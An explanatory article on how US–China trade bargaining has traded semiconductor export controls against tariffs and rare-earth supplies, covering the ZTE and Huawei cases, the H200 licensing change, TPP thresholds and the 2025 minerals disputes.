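# Chip concessions in trade negotiations and their effect on a rival's AI capability

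## Export controls, tariffs and how computing power is measured

A chip concession is a change in semiconductor policy that one government makes as part of a wider bargain with another. The conceding government may loosen or suspend an export control, which is a rule against sending a product to certain countries or buyers without a government licence, or hold back a new control it has prepared. In return it gets lower tariffs, supplies of minerals, purchases of its farm goods, or calmer relations. The United States and China have bargained over semiconductors in this way since 2018. The early disputes concerned two Chinese telecoms companies, ZTE and Huawei, but since 2025 most of the bargaining has concerned the chips that train and run artificial intelligence.

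Political scientists use the term "issue linkage" for making a settlement on one subject depend on concessions on another. The United States does this when it licenses AI chips so that China keeps exporting rare earths, and when it cuts tariffs for a third country that agrees to copy American chip controls. Analysts disagree about whether security controls should be part of such bargains.

Unlike soybeans, chips add to a country's compute, the computing power available for AI. Compute depends on how many chips the country's companies have, how fast the chips are and how long they run. More compute lets those companies train larger models and serve more users. A government cannot take back chips that have arrived, although it can restore a tariff.

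### Who makes an AI chip

Nvidia and its smaller competitor AMD, both American, design the AI chips at issue in these negotiations, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. Taiwan makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, according to Mint's *Trump administration weighs semiconductor tariffs; tech industry warns of AI setback*. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon.

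Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that feed it data quickly. SK hynix of South Korea held more than 56 percent of the HBM market in the first quarter of 2026, according to an opinion article in The Korea Times, *What U.S.' tariff push means for Korea's semiconductor industry* (2026). A last step, advanced packaging, joins memory and processor into one unit. Old and new generations of Nvidia chips use much of the same memory, processor and packaging capacity, so when supply is tight, making chips for China can leave fewer for American customers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, stressed this trade-off in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

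In China's version of this chain, Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips and the foundry SMIC manufactures them, but China struggles to make advanced processors and HBM. IFP estimated in December 2025 that Chinese output of AI chips would be 1–4 percent of US production in 2025 and 1–2 percent in 2026. This shortage makes it worthwhile for China to bargain for foreign chips.

Because so few companies operate at each step, one government can stop a sale by refusing to allow it, and the US government has the broadest authority to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, has authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 over exports from the United States, re-exports between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS can therefore block the sale of an Nvidia chip shipped from a Taiwanese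 factory to a Chinese buyer.

### What each side can put on the table

The most important American instrument is the licence, and the terms on which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications matter almost as much. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless there is a special reason to approve it, while under case-by-case review it judges each application on its merits. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), estimates that the change would bring in about 100 more applications a year, because companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal. The change covered only exports from the United States. Re-exports and transfers within China stayed under presumption of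 denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). An H200 that TSMC makes in Taiwan must therefore go to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests samples from the batch, before it can go to China under the new policy.

BIS can also target particular companies. The Entity List, which news reports usually call the trade blacklist, names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended such restrictions to firms that listed organisations own by at least 50 percent, but Washington suspended the rule that November as part of a truce with Beijing. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added several firms to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of ties to Chinese intelligence (*Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia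 fuels Washington fight over China's chip access*, 2026).

BIS can make all these changes quickly because the 2018 act lets it issue a final rule without advance notice or public comment. The H200 rule took effect the day the Federal Register published it. A president can therefore offer a chip concession in a negotiation, have the rule issued within weeks, and withdraw the concession just as quickly.

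China's strongest bargaining tool is its control over minerals. Chipmakers need gallium and germanium, and makers of high-performance magnets need rare earths, a separate group of metals. China has restricted exports of both groups and then suspended some of the restrictions. Its suspension of curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to American buyers now runs to 27 January 2027, according to Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026). China can also refuse American concessions. Its regulators banned imports of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American limits, after Washington had announced a concession on the chip.

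### Tariffs since the Supreme Court's ruling

Governments usually trade tariffs against chip policy in these deals, and the legal basis for the American tariffs changed twice in 2026. In 2025 President Donald Trump imposed tariffs on nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law for national emergencies. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the law does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. The vote was 6–3, and full refunds would exceed $130 billion, according to Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About…Managing The Aftermath*. The government had paid back $81 billion by mid-July, according to China Daily's *US government refunds $81b in illegal tariffs* (2026). Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, reported that monthly tariff revenue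 fell from a peak of over $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April.

The administration first turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a surcharge of up to 15 percent for up to 150 days. The National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs; Temporary Section 122 Surcharge Now Applies* (2026) gives the rate as 10 percent. When the surcharge expired on 24 July, the administration replaced it with duties under Section 301 of the same act, which permits tariffs after an investigation into unfair foreign trade practices. These duties cover 60 economies that, in the administration's view, fail to keep out goods made with forced labour. China's rate is 12.5 percent, according to Mondaq's *New Section 301 Tariffs Demonstrate Rededication To U.S. Trade Policy* (2026). Section 301 duties on Chinese goods that date from 2018 and concern technology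 transfer still apply on top of this rate.

Further tariffs are pending. On 25 November 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative found that industrial policy in 14 economies, including China, creates excess factory capacity that burdens American commerce (USTR, 2026). It proposed a duty of up to 20 percent on most Chinese goods. Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026) explains that the forced-labour duty would count toward this figure, so the new duty would add at most 7.5 percentage points. The proposal also includes an alternative rate for China of up to 40 percent if consultations go badly, according to The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). Hearings begin on 25 January 2027, and a final decision is due by 11 March.

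Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* lists chips, servers and most chipmaking equipment as exempt from the proposed duties unless they come from China. Separately, the US has charged a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips since 15 January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which permits tariffs on national-security grounds. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, counted seven exceptions to that duty, including one for American data centres, and noted that an official review of the data-centre exception was overdue.

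The ruling also made the truce uneven. When Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, each side suspended a 24 percent tariff on the other's goods and kept a 10 percent one. The court has since removed the American tariffs. China still charges its 10 percent and has suspended the other 24 percent until 10 January 2027, the date to which the two leaders extended the truce in September 2026, according to *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* (The Business Times, 2026). China has warned that it may adjust its countermeasures if Section 301 duties replace the tariffs the court removed.

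At the September meeting the two sides also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, The Straits Times reported in *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). Two months later China's commerce ministry was still urging Washington to finish its internal procedures so the cuts could start, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026).

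The Supreme Court's decision did not affect export controls, because they rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 rather than IEEPA. Since February 2026, a durable new tariff has required an investigation and usually hearings, while a change to chip licensing requires neither. That probably makes chip policy more convenient to use in trade negotiations than it was in 2025.

### Total processing performance and chip equivalents

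American rules sort AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure that BIS introduced in October 2023 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is the number of bits in each number. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from being rated twice as powerful just because it works at half the precision.

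The H200 performs about 990 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 2 × 990 × 8, or about 15,800. The result is the same for 16-bit numbers because the speed halves while the bit length doubles.

The October 2023 controls had TPP thresholds of 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600. The lower two applied only to chips with a high enough performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon, as described in the law-firm alert *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting Chinas Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. The H200's TPP is more than three times the highest threshold and almost ten times the lowest. The January 2026 rule set a new TPP ceiling of 21,000 for case-by-case review, well above the H200's TPP. It also added a limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, compared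 with the H200's 4,800 gigabytes per second.

Analysts measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) with the same total processing power. The H200 counts as one because it has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. According to IFP, the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so the 910C counts as about three quarters. Ten thousand 910Cs would therefore come to about 7,600 H100-equivalents on paper. They would deliver less in practice, since IFP judged Huawei's chips less reliable and its software prone to malfunction.

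IFP measured compute in B300-equivalents, a unit based on the top chip in Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Comparisons in this unit depend heavily on number format, because the B300 runs three times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, whereas the H200 and Huawei's chips cannot calculate in 4 bits. If AI companies learn to make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, each B300 will count for three times as much compute, while H200s will gain nothing. This assumption alone raised IFP's estimate of the American lead in compute produced in 2026, with no exports or smuggling, from 21-fold to 49-fold.

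### Training and inference

Equivalents of this kind measure processing speed, so they suit some kinds of work better than others. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the learned numbers that make it up, using an enormous body of text. Inference runs the finished model for users. In training, a chip works on many passages at once, so it uses each parameter it fetches from memory in many calculations. This keeps the processor busy, and its speed is usually the limit.

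During inference a model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each token. A single H200 can read the 100 gigabytes of a simple model with 100 billion one-byte parameters 48 times a second, so one user gets at most 48 tokens a second. At one multiply-accumulate per parameter, the processor could do the arithmetic for about 9,900 tokens a second, so it would spend more than 99 percent of its time waiting for memory. Operators narrow this gap by serving many users together, so that one reading of the parameters serves them all, but the chip must also fetch separate data for each conversation. Memory bandwidth remains the limit for most inference.

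A chip can be a weak concession for training but a strong one for inference. In IFP's comparison, the H200 offered about 70 percent of the B300's 8-bit processing speed per dollar but similar memory bandwidth per dollar.

### From announcement to use

A headline about a chip deal describes the first step of a process, and the later steps often happen months afterwards or not at all. There are seven links between a concession and a rival's military capability, and the effect can stop at any of them.

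1. **Announced.** A leader may promise more than the agencies have put into a rule; Trump announced H200 sales on 8 December 2025, and BIS had no rule in force until 15 January.
2. **Licensed.** BIS may refuse an application, sit on it, or attach conditions that the seller or buyer cannot accept.
3. **Accepted by the buyer's government.** Beijing may keep the chips out to protect its own chipmakers, and on the day BIS released the H200 rule Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted a remark by the White House adviser David Sacks that China was "rejecting" the chip.
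4. **Shipped.** The manufacturer may have no spare memory or packaging capacity, or may prefer to use it on newer chips.
5. **Installed.** The buyer may lack the electricity, networking equipment or engineers to put the chips to work.
6. **Used for a model.** The buyer may use the chips for video recommendations or advertising and train nothing notable on them.
7. **Used by a military.** The armed forces may never get access, or may get it and leave no public trace.

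Even without licensed chip exports, a rival can gain computing power through smuggling or remote access, which means renting chips located in another country. On 16 November 2026, BIS moved against large-scale renting by Chinese companies with a rule that requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre worldwide that sells large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The gain from a concession is therefore the difference between the compute a country ends up with and the compute it would have had anyway, its counterfactual baseline.

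### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April–July 2018 | The Commerce Department bans American sales to ZTE, then lifts the ban; the first Section 301 tariffs on China begin |
| May 2019 | BIS adds Huawei to the Entity List |
| January 2020 | The United States and China sign the "Phase One" trade deal |
| October 2022 | BIS introduces broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools for China |
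| October 2023 | BIS adopts TPP and tightens the limits |
| April–July 2025 | China puts some rare earths under export licensing; Washington restricts the H20, then agrees to license it |
| September–October 2025 | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule; China widens its rare-earth controls; Malaysia and Cambodia sign trade deals with export-control clauses; Trump and Xi agree the Busan truce |
| November 2025 | Washington decides against selling China a version of its Blackwell chips |
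| December 2025–January 2026 | Trump announces H200 sales and BIS changes its review policy |
| 20 February 2026 | The Supreme Court strikes down the IEEPA tariffs |
| 24 July 2026 | Section 301 forced-labour tariffs replace the Section 122 surcharge |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi extend the truce to 10 January 2027 |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS releases its rule on remote access |
| 25 November 2026 | The US Trade Representative proposes new tariffs on 14 economies |

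## ZTE and Huawei, 2018–2020

American chips became part of the US–China tariff talks in the spring of 2018 through an export-control penalty on ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment. In March 2017, ZTE admitted 380 violations of US export rules. It had supplied routers, microprocessors and servers to Iran, and had set up a team of employees to destroy the records during the investigation. ZTE agreed to civil and criminal penalties of $1.19 billion, of which BIS suspended $300 million. BIS also held in reserve a seven-year denial order, which would bar ZTE from any dealings in goods, software or technology subject to US export rules.

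ZTE broke its probation within months. It had told the US government in two letters that it was disciplining 39 employees involved in the scheme. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked in February 2018 for their job titles, pay and bonuses, ZTE conceded that the letters were false. It had not sent the reprimands, and nearly all of the employees had received their 2016 bonuses. The *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* records ZTE's defence that lying on purpose would have been irrational, because a ban "would effectively destroy the Company". BIS activated the suspended denial order on 15 April 2018, to run until March 2025.

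ZTE's prediction was close to right. The order barred anyone, American or foreign, from sending ZTE items subject to US export rules or servicing American equipment it already owned. US companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, including Qualcomm's chips and Corning's glass, according to JD Supra. That share understates ZTE's dependence, because it could not sell a phone that lacked a processor. In early May the company, which had more than 70,000 employees, said it had halted its main operations, according to Truthdig's *Trump Is Trying to Save Jobs—in China*.

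### The president's reversal and the June settlement

On 13 May 2018 President Trump tweeted that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business". He wrote that "too many jobs in China" had been lost and that he had instructed the Commerce Department to act (Trump, 2018). The Wall Street Journal reported that no interagency discussion had preceded the message, and that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, who was leading the trade talks, was also the key player on ZTE (quoted in WBUR, 2018). Reuters reported that Chinese negotiators had made addressing the ZTE ban a precondition for continuing the talks (cited in Asia Times, 2018).

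Members of the administration disagreed publicly about whether this was issue linkage. According to the Alliance for American Manufacturing, the president's chief economic adviser described the ZTE matter as an enforcement question "divorced from the trade story", and the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, took the same position. On 14 May Trump contradicted them both, writing that the decision reflected "the larger trade deal" under negotiation and his relationship with Xi. He also noted that ZTE bought many of its parts from American companies. The Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted Michael Wessel, a longtime member of a congressional commission on China, who called the reversal a "bad sign for upcoming trade talks" because ZTE had already broken the rules twice.

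The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and ZTE signed a new settlement on 7 June. BIS's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* (2018) set a civil penalty of $1.761 billion. ZTE had paid $361 million of this in 2017 and owed another $1 billion within 60 days. It had to put the remaining $400 million in escrow at an American bank for ten years, which it would forfeit if it broke the terms. Including earlier fines to other agencies, ZTE would pay about $1.9 billion in cash, compared with $892 million under the first settlement.

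ZTE also had to replace its entire board within 30 days and dismiss every executive at or above the rank of senior vice president. For ten years, it would pay for a compliance coordinator chosen by BIS, who would have a staff of at least six and access to the company's records and personnel. American officials could check how ZTE used controlled goods inside China without following the two governments' existing understanding on such checks. A new ten-year denial order could take effect if ZTE committed further violations. The Commerce Department (2018) lifted the ban in July, after ZTE deposited the escrow money, and described the terms as the strictest it had ever imposed in such a case.

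The June 2018 settlement imposed heavier financial penalties and stricter supervision on ZTE than the 2017 settlement had. In return, the seven-year ban was lifted after about three months. The settlement contained nothing about tariffs or farm purchases, and ZTE declared in it that nobody had made it any other promises, so the official documents do not show what China gave for the reprieve. If Washington expected calm in return, it got little, since the first Section 301 tariffs took effect in the month the ban ended.

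Thompson Hine (2018), a law firm, asked in June whether Congress would block the ZTE deal. The Senate voted to restore the ban as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped the provision from the final text. The final act, which Trump signed that August, also contained the Export Control Reform Act.

The concession had little direct effect on Chinese AI because it restored the supply of parts for phones and network equipment, and ZTE was not a significant maker of AI systems. The episode mattered mainly because Chinese companies and officials could infer from it that a single order could halt a company of ZTE's size within weeks.

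### Huawei: the listing and the Osaka promise

On 16 May 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates, in 26 destinations, to the Entity List, with a presumption that export licence applications would be denied. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (BIS, 2019) cited a 13-count US indictment that accused Huawei of evading sanctions on Iran. Four days later BIS issued a 90-day temporary general licence that allowed some transactions to continue while customers who relied on Huawei equipment found other suppliers.

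Chinese officials demanded an end to the supply ban before Trump and Xi met at the Group of 20 summit in Osaka, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump, in Japan for G-20, begins meetings ahead of talks with Putin* (2019). After the meeting, on 29 June, Trump told reporters that American companies could go on selling to Huawei if the equipment posed "no great national emergency problem". In the same deal, he agreed not to put new tariffs on about $325 billion of Chinese goods, though existing tariffs stayed, and China was to start buying large amounts of American farm produce. When asked about the rest of the Huawei dispute, he said, "We'll have to save that until the very end," according to the White House transcript. In *Tweets of June 29, 2019*, Trump attributed the relief to requests from both Xi and American technology companies.

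Ten days later, Ross explained the promise. His department would issue licences where a sale did not threaten national security, and would try to avoid simply handing American companies' revenue to foreign competitors. But Huawei stayed on the Entity List, the same items needed licences as before, and the presumption of denial still applied (Ross, 2019, *Remarks by U.S. Commerce Secretary Wilbur L. Ross*). Brown and Lim (2019), in *SinoTech*, had called the outcome a "slight reprieve", which seems fair.

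Suppliers did not know which sales would qualify for approval. Alper and Freifeld (2019), in *U.S. to approve sales it deems safe to blacklisted Huawei*, reported that industry observers were unsure which products would pass, and the law firm Winston & Strawn noted later that month that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published no guidance. In August the Commerce Department (2019) extended the temporary licence by another 90 days to give consumers time to move away from Huawei's equipment. At the same time, BIS listed 46 more affiliates because Huawei might otherwise buy through them, according to its *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List and Revision of Entries* (2019). The department did not begin issuing individual licences until November.

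Less than two months after Trump promised relief at Osaka, BIS put more of Huawei under restriction. The two actions were compatible, because Trump had promised to allow sales of American products, not to remove the company from the Entity List. Anyone who read the Osaka announcement as the end of the ban would have greatly overestimated what Huawei could buy.

### What the Phase One agreement left out

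The negotiations never reached the "very end" that Trump had mentioned. The two governments signed their Phase One trade deal on 15 January 2020 and left the harder questions for a second phase, which they never concluded. The text, USTR's *Economic and Trade Agreement*, begins with a shared interest in growing trade and "market-based outcomes". Its chapters cover intellectual property, technology transfer, farm goods, financial services, exchange rates and Chinese purchases. China agreed to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 combined than it would have at its 2017 level.

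The agreement contains no American commitment to loosen an export control, and it does not mention Huawei or the Entity List. Its chapter on technology transfer addresses the American complaint that China pressured companies to hand over know-how. The closest it comes to a promise about supply is a general undertaking by the United States to take appropriate steps to make its goods and services available for purchase, which falls well short of a duty to license chips. China therefore accepted purchase targets without getting the relief for Huawei that its officials had demanded before Osaka. China's State Council Information Office (2025) later presented the agreement as the product of dialogue and accused Washington of pursuing policies "aimed at containing and suppressing China" since 2018.

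### The 2020 rules on foreign-made chips

No treaty obligation prevented BIS from tightening the Huawei controls, and it did so four months after the signing. The 2019 listing had covered American goods and foreign goods with enough American content, normally more than 25 percent by value for sales to China, which left a large gap. The subsidiary HiSilicon designed many of Huawei's chips, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. Little of their value came from American parts, so TSMC could keep delivering them.

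In May 2020 BIS closed this gap by changing the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. The new version required foreign factories that used controlled American chipmaking tools to get a licence before supplying Huawei with chips that Huawei had designed. The rule covered TSMC because every advanced foundry used such tools. Chips already in production could ship until mid-September.

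Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies. In August 2020 BIS extended the rule to foreign-made chips produced with American technology whenever Huawei was a party to the sale, whoever had designed them. BIS also let the temporary general licence lapse. It continued to review licence applications case by case for chips that served only networks older than 5G, and in November Qualcomm obtained a licence to sell processors for 4G phones to Huawei.

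Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, described American chipmakers as reluctant participants in a trade conflict led by others, whereas in the 1980s they had led the one with Japan. The ZTE and Huawei cases both fit this description. The chipmakers wanted to sell, and Trump cited their wishes when he eased the controls on both firms, but by 2020 officials who put security first had prevailed over the chipmakers on Huawei.

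### Why one control gave way and the other tightened

The ZTE and Huawei cases differed partly for legal reasons. A denial order punishes past violations, so BIS could lift ZTE's in exchange for money, dismissals and supervision, and one assistant secretary could approve the deal. A place on the Entity List, where Huawei was put, rests on a judgement about future risk, which a payment does not remove. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury departments can add a company to the list by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

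The departments that decide which companies are on the Entity List all answer to the president, so a determined president could probably have got Huawei removed. Trump chose instead to keep the listing as something to bargain with in the last round of the talks. This put China at a disadvantage that the ZTE deal had not. The ZTE settlement had written terms that both sides could check, whereas the relief offered at Osaka depended on licences that officials could delay or refuse, and Beijing had no terms to enforce when they did.

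### Did these episodes push China towards self-sufficiency?

The ZTE shock and the Huawei ban only partly explain China's push to make its own chips, though many people in the chip industry credit them with it. Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and adopted Made in China 2025, an industrial plan with targets for domestic production, in 2015. American officials were reacting to that programme when they tightened controls, so causation ran in both directions. Bown and Wang (2024) list the rise of China's chip industry, and the fear that governments will use trade dependencies as weapons, among the concerns behind new industrial policy elsewhere.

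The episodes may have made the effort larger and more urgent. The second phase of the Chinese fund, launched in October 2019, had about 204 billion yuan, roughly 50% more than the first. The timing suggests a connection, but a planned successor fund might have grown anyway.

Huawei announced its Ascend line of AI chips in October 2018, seven months before BIS listed the company. Chips take years to design, so the listing cannot explain why Huawei entered the business, and the ZTE ban, only six months before the announcement, is an unlikely cause as well. TSMC manufactured the first Ascend chips until the 2020 rules stopped it from doing so, which forced Huawei to turn to SMIC in China. The rules also made Huawei a captive customer for Chinese foundries and toolmakers, which had struggled to win orders from companies that could buy better chips abroad. Even so, Chinese output of AI chips has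 stayed small.

Later Chinese progress is even harder to attribute to the events of 2018–2020, because much else happened afterward. Bown (2021), in *The Missing Chips*, argued that the trade and technology war had disrupted supply chains and contributed to the global chip shortage, which alone gave governments a reason to want factories at home. In 2022, Washington moved from keeping a steady technological lead to actively limiting China's capabilities, according to the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*. The 2022 export controls covered the whole country, and any Chinese investment after that date is at least as likely to be a response to them as to the events of 2018–2020.

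Some argue that renewed sales reduce a buyer's incentive to build substitutes, a claim made again in 2025 over Nvidia's H20. But if Washington can revoke the reprieve, the buyer still fears being cut off and has time to stockpile and find other suppliers. Huawei had 16 months to do so between its listing and the September 2020 cut-off. Huawei, whose supply Washington cut, became a leading maker of AI chips, while ZTE, whose supply it restored, did not. This is weak evidence about the effect of concessions, because Huawei was far larger and already had HiSilicon's engineers and a working AI chip before the cut-off.

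## Chip controls exchanged for rare earths in 2025

When Beijing sought relief for Huawei in 2019, it had mainly farm purchases to offer in return. By 2025 it could also halt factories in other countries, because China refines most of the world's rare earths, makes nearly all of the magnets that contain them, and had begun to require export licences for both. The United States imposed new chip controls that year, then lifted some of them and suspended a rule it had only just issued, largely to get those exports moving again.

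### What the metals do and who produces them

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Permanent magnets account for about 95 percent of their consumption by value, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s lead in critical minerals*. Rare-earth magnets are very strong for their size, so engineers choose them for motors that have to be small, such as those that work a car's brakes, steering, fuel injectors and power seats. Arms makers put them in F-35 fighters, Tomahawk missiles, radar and drones. Two of the heavier rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when hot. Another, yttrium, goes into the coatings that stop jet engines from melting.

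Gallium goes mainly into chips. Gallium nitride chips handle electric power in data centres and electric vehicles and drive military radar. One battery of the American THAAD missile-defence system needs about 77 kilograms of gallium, according to *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, a 2026 analysis by Hart and Funaiole for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The International Energy Agency estimates that by 2030 AI data centres may need gallium equal to a tenth of today's world supply. Germanium goes into infrared lenses and fibre-optic cable. Antimony hardens the lead in ammunition and batteries and also goes into flame retardants.

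China's share of rare-earth production rises with each step from mine to magnet. In 2024 it mined 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 percent of them and made 94 percent of sintered magnets, the strongest type, according to the International Energy Agency. Its refining share fell to 85 percent in 2025 as plants opened in the United States and Malaysia. China also produces 99 percent of primary gallium, roughly 60 percent of refined germanium and around half of mined antimony.

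### How a licence stops a factory

China began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium in 2023 and at first approved most applications. On 3 December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Biden administration had widened its chip controls the day before, and observers mostly saw the ban as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China also began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets containing them.

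Licensing delays can have much of the effect of a ban, although China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) is formally correct that its "export controls are not export bans". The Chinese exporter must name the foreign customer and say what the goods are for, and cannot ship them while officials take up to 45 working days to decide. *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026), a study of Chinese customs data for the monitoring group Global Trade Alert, reports that some manufacturers abroad held only about a week's stock of magnets when the April rules took effect.

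Exports fell sharply in April and May. Carmakers in the United States and Europe cut output and temporarily closed some plants, the IEA found. Ford halted its Explorer assembly line in Chicago for a week in May. The missing magnets cost perhaps a few dollars per car, while the car sells for about $40,000, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *For Critical Minerals, Money Isn’t the Problem. Commitment Is*. ZTE had been in the same position in 2018, when it could not sell a phone without an American processor. In both cases a cheap missing part held up the whole product, so the government controlling that part could do damage far beyond the value of the trade.

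Licensing also suits bargaining better than an outright ban because officials can speed up or slow down approvals for one country, industry or buyer without publishing anything. This leaves the other side unsure whether a change in pace is deliberate policy or routine administration.

### Geneva, London and the chip-design software

The first attempt to restore magnet exports came at talks in Geneva on 10 and 11 May 2025, and the two governments issued a joint statement on the 12th. Each side cut its tariffs on the other by 115 percentage points for 90 days. The White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) that China would "eliminate retaliation", and American officials took this to include the rare-earth licences, but China then granted few of them. Chinese officials, meanwhile, objected to a BIS warning to companies, issued the day after the joint statement, that using Huawei's Ascend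 AI chips anywhere in the world could break American rules.

In late May BIS sent letters telling the three companies that dominate electronic design automation (EDA), the software used to design chips, to obtain a licence before supplying Chinese customers. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA is the mainly American software arm of the German group Siemens. EDA software turns an engineer's coded description of what a chip should do into a layout of up to billions of transistors, simulates the chip to check that signals arrive on time, and checks the layout against the rules of the factory that will make it, which nobody can do by hand for a modern processor. Washington also held up exports of jet-engine parts and of ethane, a raw material for plastics.

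American and Chinese negotiators met again in London on 9 and 10 June. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* says the resulting deal covered rare earths, tariffs and visas for Chinese students, and predicts that the truce will be temporary. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in London that as rare earth shipments resumed, Washington would lift the measures it had imposed while they were not arriving. In early July BIS withdrew the letters, and the three companies restored their Chinese customers' access.

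The cut-off lasted about six weeks. Chinese firms that already had the design software installed could generally keep using it, though without updates or technical support, and an advanced chip takes a year or more to design. The direct effect on Chinese AI chips was therefore probably slight. A longer ban would have hurt more but would not have ended Chinese chip design. Huawei lost normal access to the same tools after BIS listed it in 2019, but still released new Ascend chips.

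Measured against the counterfactual baseline, China gained nothing here, because it only got back software that it had been free to buy until late May. But the control was used differently than in the ZTE case. There, BIS was punishing a violation, and the president only later made the punishment a bargaining matter. In 2025, officials imposed a chip control during a minerals dispute and openly offered to remove it once the minerals flowed.

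### The reported freeze of July 2025

On 28 July 2025, as negotiators met again in Stockholm, the Financial Times reported that the administration had frozen new restrictions on technology exports to China. According to its sources, who included current and former officials, BIS had been told in recent months to avoid tough moves against China, to protect the trade talks and help Trump secure a meeting with President Xi. By then, Washington had also agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which officials linked to the same bargain.

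The report of a freeze relies on unnamed sources, and a freeze leaves no notice or rule that outsiders could check. The report is consistent with BIS issuing few restrictions on China that summer. The pause was over by 12 September, when BIS added 23 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. Its effect depends on which rules BIS would otherwise have issued, which nobody outside the government knows. It might have delayed a control on chipmaking parts by a quarter, or delayed nothing important.

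### The Affiliates Rule and China's reply

On 29 September, BIS released the Affiliates Rule, which uses a 50 percent ownership test. Until then, Entity List restrictions had not automatically applied to a listed company's subsidiaries.

Ten days later, on 9 October, China announced its most far-reaching mineral controls yet, due to take effect on 1 December. Foreign companies would need Chinese approval to export magnets made with Chinese technology, or magnets in which Chinese heavy rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Chinese officials would refuse most applications that involved foreign militaries and judge those for semiconductors one by one. Evenett described the scheme as a counterpart to the American foreign direct product rule, which Washington had used in 2020 to stop TSMC making Huawei's chips in Taiwan. According to one assessment he cites, even a processor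 made in the United States and sent to an American laboratory might have needed Chinese approval. Baskaran (2025), in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, judged that the controls strengthened Beijing's bargaining position ahead of the planned meeting between the two presidents.

Trump responded on 10 October by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on "all critical software", which would have revived the spring threat on a larger scale. The MOFCOM spokesperson described China's controls as a normal refinement of its export system and said that China's list had roughly 900 items, compared with more than 3,000 on the American one. But in the same answer, the spokesperson complained that Washington had introduced a string of measures, including the Affiliates Rule, in the 20 days after trade talks in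 Madrid.

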